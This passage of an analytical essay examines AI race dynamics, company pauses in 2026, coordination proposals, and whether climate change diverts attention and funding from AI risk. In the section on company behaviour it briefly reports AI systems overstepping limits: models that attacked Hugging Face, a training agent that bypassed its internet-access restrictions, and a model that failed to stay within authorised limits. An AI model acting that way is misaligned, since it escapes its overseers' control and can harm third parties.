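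*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of impatience from that of competition. Its model uses the scenario from Gan's study of safety compute, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that was best for all three would extend it to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

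In Gan's model, one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.083. A laboratory that discounted future profits and ignored the harm to its rivals, but had no prize to win, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. The contest to be first explains the difference between the two figures. Impatience could explain the same behaviour only if the laboratories discounted profits by nearly 3 per cent a month, compared with the model's 0.25 per cent.

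These figures describe a scenario. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that the contest is that strong. But it shows how little difference patience might make. In the model, if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, all of them would slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

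### Is coming first worth so much?

The race models depend on the winner getting a large prize. An article in Lawfare casts doubt on this, because rivals quickly copy advances in AI and AI products gain little from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. In Tan's model, a company would have no reason to go first if the second company got half the prize. But if rivals copy safety methods just as quickly, a company has less reason to pay for safety research.

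Anthropic gets most of its revenue from new models, which suggests that a lead is valuable but short-lived, so a company has to keep regaining it.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also lead companies to delay a release so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature releases become more likely when the first company gains a large advantage and when the companies' technologies are similar. The second condition seems to fit today's leading models fairly well.

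*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how pairs of people behave in a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules. In each round, a safe choice moved a player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end won a prize. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a company would lose everything it had earned.

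Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour both led players to make unsafe choices. The danger fell only on the company that took the risk, so people may cut corners in a race even when they would bear the whole loss themselves. But a game with small stakes is weak evidence about how executives decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### When customers pay for safety

Competition can increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. So the agency is willing to train a safer version itself or pay the AI company more for one.

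In a simple case of the model, the amount of safety training that an agency wants is proportional to

√(b·A/λ)

where b reflects how much accidents cost, A is how strongly the agency's profits depend on its costs, and λ is the price of training data. If accidents become four times as expensive, the agency wants twice as much training.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Each agency therefore generally spends more on safety than would be best for the profits of the industry as a whole, because part of what it gains is another agency's loss. But competition also lowers profits, and in some cases the agencies end up spending less on safety.

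The AI company has a reason to invest too, because one improvement to its model helps every agency that uses it. But it may still spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of what the improvement saves its customers, much as a company gets only part of the benefit of research that its rivals copy.

Tsoy considers errors such as offensive replies and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. A bank has good reason to pay for an AI agent that won't delete its records, but little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the bank would bear hardly any of the harm. By paying for agents that follow instructions, customers may help prevent a loss of control, if the training that keeps an agent within its instructions in a bank also does so in a laboratory. But that training might not work as well on a much more capable model,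 and a customer would have no way to tell.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy used to promise to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company removed this unconditional promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic was still a private company, so public shareholders could not have forced the change. One could defend the new policy as more honest, since a promise the company would have broken under pressure protected nobody.

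OpenAI slowed some of its work without waiting for its rivals. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

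OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused its riskier training for several weeks, and delayed a model to guard against theft.

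These decisions are evidence against the simplest race models, in which no company slows down alone. They fit the customer model better, because few businesses would buy an agent that ignores its limits. Most of the pauses lasted only weeks and followed embarrassing incidents. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if a company held back a profitable model because of a danger that had not yet caused trouble and that customers did not care about.

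Governments forced some delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after American officials became concerned about its abilities. These cases show that a government can slow a release, but they provide little evidence about what companies do on their own.

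### Requests for a common pace

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

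The letter said that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. If that is right, an agreement would need penalties, because each company would gain by breaking it. But if Hassabis meant what he said at the forum, he would rather stop than race if everyone else stops. Companies with that preference might need only a reliable way to check that the others had stopped.

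In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

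Evaluators are the easiest part of the proposal, since a company can admit them without losing much speed. They could also make the rest easier by quickly confirming that a company had paused, which would give its rivals the information that Fudenberg and Koh consider so important. The evaluators would have to stay inside each company, because a single visit could not show whether training resumed the following week.

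A company may ask for common rules out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies can gain from a rule that binds everyone, because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. A company that is ahead may also like a rule that stops others from catching up. These motives are a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the rule, though they don't make the rule bad.

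By early December, these requests had not produced a common limit on speed in the United States. The White House accord came closest because it brought the main American rivals into one agreement, but Gan notes that it does not address how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could make the companies more careful but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster.

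A company could also slow down first and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the company's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Anthropic's change of policy in February makes it harder for any company to be convincing, since competitors have seen how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise.

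### The United States and China

Even if the American companies agreed on a slower pace, they would still worry about their Chinese rivals. The American and Chinese governments have much the same problem. Each might prefer that both countries slow down, but fear being the only one to do so. States are also likely to be more hostile to each other than companies are, because a government may expect a rival with superior AI to dominate it militarily.

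Polborn compares AI with the race to build an atomic bomb in 1942, when American and German scientists each feared that the other side would succeed first. German officials decided that year not to try to build a bomb during the war. The Allies did not find convincing evidence of this until late 1944, and for more than two years they raced against a rival that had largely dropped out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay in finding out can keep a race going until disaster.

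AI would be easier to monitor in some ways, because large data centres are hard to hide. But a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also encourages secrecy. A government that hides its progress will find it hard to prove that it has stopped.

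An agreement between the two countries would not bind anyone else. The same paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably can't afford enough chips to compete with the leaders today. But even a few careful developers can be dangerous together. Suppose ten of them each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the same dangerous system is safe to release. If they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

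One government could use the channel on AI incidents agreed in September to tell the other that it had paused a project. The other would still need a way to check, and neither has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

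## Do climate change and other causes take attention and money from AI risk?

Some people argue that AI risk is neglected because attention, legislative time and donations are limited, so established causes leave less for newer ones. Negotiating inspections with China, for example, would take time that officials also need for other problems, which in 2026 included a war with Iran, rising prices and climate change.

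Climate change has a larger budget than AI risk, but that alone doesn't prove that it takes attention or money from AI risk. A foundation that cancels a $5 million AI grant to pay for a climate project has displaced AI work. But if its donors would never have paid for AI work, its climate budget takes no money from AI safety, even if it runs to billions.

### Why attention might run out

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first, only specialists worry about the problem. Then something alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can solve the problem. They lose interest as they realise how much a solution would cost, and another problem takes its place. Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that directly harm only a minority and whose causes benefit many other people.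 AI fits this description quite well, because AI agents have harmed few people so far and many find them useful.

In Downs's account, however, new problems push out old ones, so the alarm about AI in 2026 should have threatened attention to climate change, not the other way round. Downs also noticed that older causes have an advantage, because the agencies and programmes that governments create while people are interested often survive afterwards, and the people who run them can keep asking for money.

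The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the limits on legislators' attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress can deal with many subjects at once by leaving each to a committee and the specialists around it, and policy on these subjects usually changes slowly. Party leaders and the president can concentrate on only a few subjects at a time, but policy on those can change abruptly. There should therefore be much more competition for the leaders' time than for a committee's. The incoming committee leaders who opposed a special House committee on AI evidently thought they had time for the subject.

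A third theory is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one threat, they should worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber called this the "finite pool of worry". Two other psychologists, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, had a similar idea about losses. In 1991, they found that people would rather receive two large pieces of bad news on different days than on the same day, and suggested that people have a limited capacity to cope with losses, which recovers over time. Earlier researchers found support for Weber's theory after the 2008 financial crisis, when people became more doubtful about climate change. But a recession also makes climate policy harder to afford, which may have given people another reason to doubt that it was necessary.

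### What happened to climate concern during Covid

Covid-19 provided a better test because it gave almost everyone a new worry within a few weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019. They surveyed 1,858 of the same people again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown, so they could measure how individuals had changed.

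They found that concern about climate change hardly fell. The average answer did not change significantly on three of the four questions about how serious the problem was. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Fifty-five per cent considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, and 33 per cent thought the opposite.

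This is fairly strong evidence against the theory, though the survey measured beliefs more than feelings. Someone can believe that climate change is serious while worrying about it less often. School strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may also have raised concern about the climate, hiding a fall caused by Covid. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely because Covid affected people far more directly.

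Attention to climate change did fall. In the roughly 124 million UK tweets the study examined, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the following months. But 1.5 per cent of tweets in those months mentioned Covid, so climate change could have supplied only about a twentieth of the attention that Covid gained.

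*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people thought and worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* reported the team's preliminary results, which came from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about Covid increased tended to worry more about climate change too. The pandemic also drew attention to unemployment and the economy, which it directly affected, while attention to terrorism fell. A new threat may therefore reduce attention to unrelated problems and increase attention to related ones.

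Other evidence better supports the theory of a finite pool of worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger when Covid cases and deaths rose, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). But different people may have been tweeting about climate change by then, so this doesn't show that anyone worried less. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for the theory mixed.

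The difference between worry and attention matters in politics. People who are worried about AI but busy thinking about petrol prices will support a safety law when a pollster asks, but won't write to their senator about it. An event that brings AI back into the news could be enough to revive the pressure for a law, whereas if people had stopped worrying, campaigners would have to persuade them again.

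None of these studies measured concern about AI. Evensen and colleagues suggested that over the years climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. AI is a newer worry, so people may find it easier to forget.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

People who work on AI disagree about which of its dangers get too much attention. An essay in the magazine Noema argued that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It added that work on these problems could also reduce longer-term risks.

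In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, accept that AI poses long-term risks. But they object that longtermists' calculations let huge numbers of future people outweigh any harm to people alive today. They also think warnings about extinction benefit AI companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for the harm they already cause.

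Their main evidence of distraction is about money and political access. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, paid for a fellowship that placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about AI catastrophes gained influence, but the Senate might not have done more about discrimination or surveillance without them.

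Their objection to longtermism also doesn't apply to everyone who wants more spending on AI safety. The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, for example, don't depend on future generations. And warnings about catastrophe began to hurt the companies in 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model and senators began to discuss new laws.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their headline experiments to test whether such warnings distract the public. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

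Participants who read about existential risks became more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they thought the harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this difference was not quite statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It was the clearest sign of distraction, but it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

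These results make it unlikely that a few alarming articles make readers stop caring about biased algorithms or job losses. But participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, while editors have limited space on the front page and regulators have a fixed number of staff. Sisco and colleagues' results suggest that worry may hold steady while attention shifts, so the participants' ratings may not test AlgorithmWatch's argument.

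In June 2023, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

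Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough safety standard for AI. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts a few hours and the estimates for AI cover decades. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Anyone who sets aside the risk of extinction needs to be very sure that it is negligible, and Nature's editors could not have been that sure.

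The editorial is evidence that some people want to move attention away from catastrophic risks, but not that they have succeeded. Price himself wants one community to work on both kinds of danger, which would be easiest where the same measure helps with both. For example, requiring companies to report serious incidents could reveal an agent that discriminates against job applicants as well as one that escapes its restrictions.

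### What voters ranked above AI in 2026

Just before the American elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked which of 16 issues were very important to people's votes. AI came eleventh and climate policy thirteenth. If climate change crowded out AI, one would expect voters to care much more about climate change than about AI.

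| Issue | All registered voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Healthcare | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Energy policy | 54% | 48% | 62% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

*Share who called the issue very important to their vote. Source: Pew Research Center.*

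The survey in Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) included 3,917 registered voters, so the small gap of three percentage points between AI and climate change is probably not just chance. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call each issue very important. If caring about one left less room for the other, the party more concerned about climate change might be expected to care less about AI. This is weak evidence against such a trade-off, though, because Democrats also rated most issues as more important than Republicans did in a separate Gallup poll, reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

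Climate change came last of the 11 issues in that poll, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. It was extremely important to 29 per cent of voters, compared with 50 per cent for both the economy and healthcare and 47 per cent for the war in Iran. If any issue crowded AI out of the campaign, it was more likely to be the economy, healthcare or the war than climate change.

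How high AI ranks also depends on how pollsters ask the question. A September poll by Emerson placed AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*. But when Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates to discuss, without giving them a list, 29 per cent named an economic concern and no other subject got more than 9 per cent. Evidently, many people who call AI important when they see it on a list don't mention it unprompted.

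Voters who don't treat AI as very important to their vote may still think it is dangerous. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, while only 44 per cent told Pew that it was very important to their vote. A voter who fears AI but can't afford her electricity bill may sensibly choose the candidate who promises to lower it. She may also find that both candidates say the same about AI, or nothing at all. Even people who vote on AI may be thinking of jobs or data centres, so the 44 per cent doesn't measure concern about catastrophe.

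### Would climate donors have paid for AI safety?

Climate change gets far more money from donors than AI safety does. The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that donors worldwide gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to reduce climate change in 2023, about 20 per cent more than the year before. No equally thorough count exists for AI safety, but Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had given it $336 million over several years, an average of tens of millions of dollars a year. Even if all other donors together gave as much again, climate change would still have received roughly a hundred times as much.

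The gap doesn't show that climate change took money from AI safety. Less than 2 per cent of the world's charitable giving went to reducing climate change, so if AI safety loses money to other causes, it has probably lost much more to religion, universities and hospitals. Climate giving and AI safety research also grew over the same years. AI safety research might have grown faster without the competition, but there is no sign that growth in one reduced the other.

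Whether other causes take money from AI risk depends mostly on how particular donors choose. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is unusual in comparing very different causes before deciding where to give. It also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so an extra dollar for AI safety could well come from one of those. Climate change is less likely to compete with AI safety for its money.

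Most climate donors have a narrower purpose. Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion in 2020 for a fund to protect the climate and nature, and AI safety was probably not his second choice. Some climate donors have started to pay for AI work, but mostly on problems other than safety. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which helped to found ClimateWorks, joined nine other foundations in 2025 in a $500 million programme called Humanity AI. Its subjects include democracy, education and jobs, so AI's present harms may compete with AI safety for this money more than climate change does.

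People who made their money from AI may soon donate more than any climate donor could redirect. The equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away is worth over $112 billion, although its value changes with the share price and they have not promised it to AI safety. If 1 per cent of it went to AI safety each year, that would be more than $1.1 billion annually, which is more than Shulman and Thornley wanted the US government to spend.

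### The competition for chips and researchers

Capability research competes with safety research much more directly than climate change and other causes do. Both kinds of research use the same chips and employ people with the same skills, and often the same managers decide how much each gets. When OpenAI expanded its safety work in 2026, some of the researchers came from its other teams.

If Anthropic moved one percentage point of its compute for training, research and internal use to safety, its safety teams would gain compute worth about $119 million a year, at the company's spending rate in the first half of 2026. To match that, donors around the world would have to move about 1 per cent of everything they give to reduce climate change, and the recipients would still have to compete with AI companies for chips and staff.

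High salaries at AI companies make it harder for non-profit safety groups to hire. An engineer who can earn several million dollars a year building more capable models has to give up a lot to join one. More donations would help these groups pay better, but the AI companies could raise their own offers. Climate groups rarely compete for the same engineers.

Safety research and capability research compete only partly, because some research serves both. But that competition can explain a shortage of safety research even without climate change. Competition from climate change could explain the shortage only through government money or public pressure, and polls suggest that climate change mattered little to most American voters in 2026.

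### Data centres and shared opponents

People concerned about climate change and people concerned about AI risk can also be political allies. Data centres use a lot of electricity, some of it from burning gas or coal, so people who worry about emissions have a reason to oppose them. So do people who worry about the speed of AI development, because more chips allow companies to train more powerful models. In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress to halt the construction of new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had also warned that people might lose control of AI, called for a halt the same month.

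In Pew's survey, 61 per cent of voters said they disliked political leaders who support data centres near them, and only 8 per cent said they liked such leaders. Even among Republicans, the figures were 44 and 14 per cent. A separate poll found that 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

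Sisco and colleagues' results would suggest this, since concern about a new problem can spread to related ones. But the alliance may not last. A company could satisfy many residents by paying for its own power plant, and many environmentalists by making it a solar one, without making the AI models any safer. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can build it somewhere else. And campaigners who presented AI safety as a climate issue might lose support from Republicans, who were more than twice as likely to call AI very important as to say the same of climate policy.

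At least inside technology companies, AI has probably taken more attention and money from climate change than the reverse. Google reported in 2024 that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 48 per cent since 2019, and Microsoft reported a rise of 29 per cent since 2020. Both cited data centres as a major reason, and both had promised to eliminate or more than offset their emissions by 2030. Later that year, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back.

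Hassabis made a more careful version of this argument in 2025, when he said that AI would help the climate far more than its energy use would harm it. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if solutions such as AI-designed fusion power don't arrive in time. The same question applies to any company that neglects a problem because it expects future AI to solve it, including one that puts off safety research because it expects its future models to do it.
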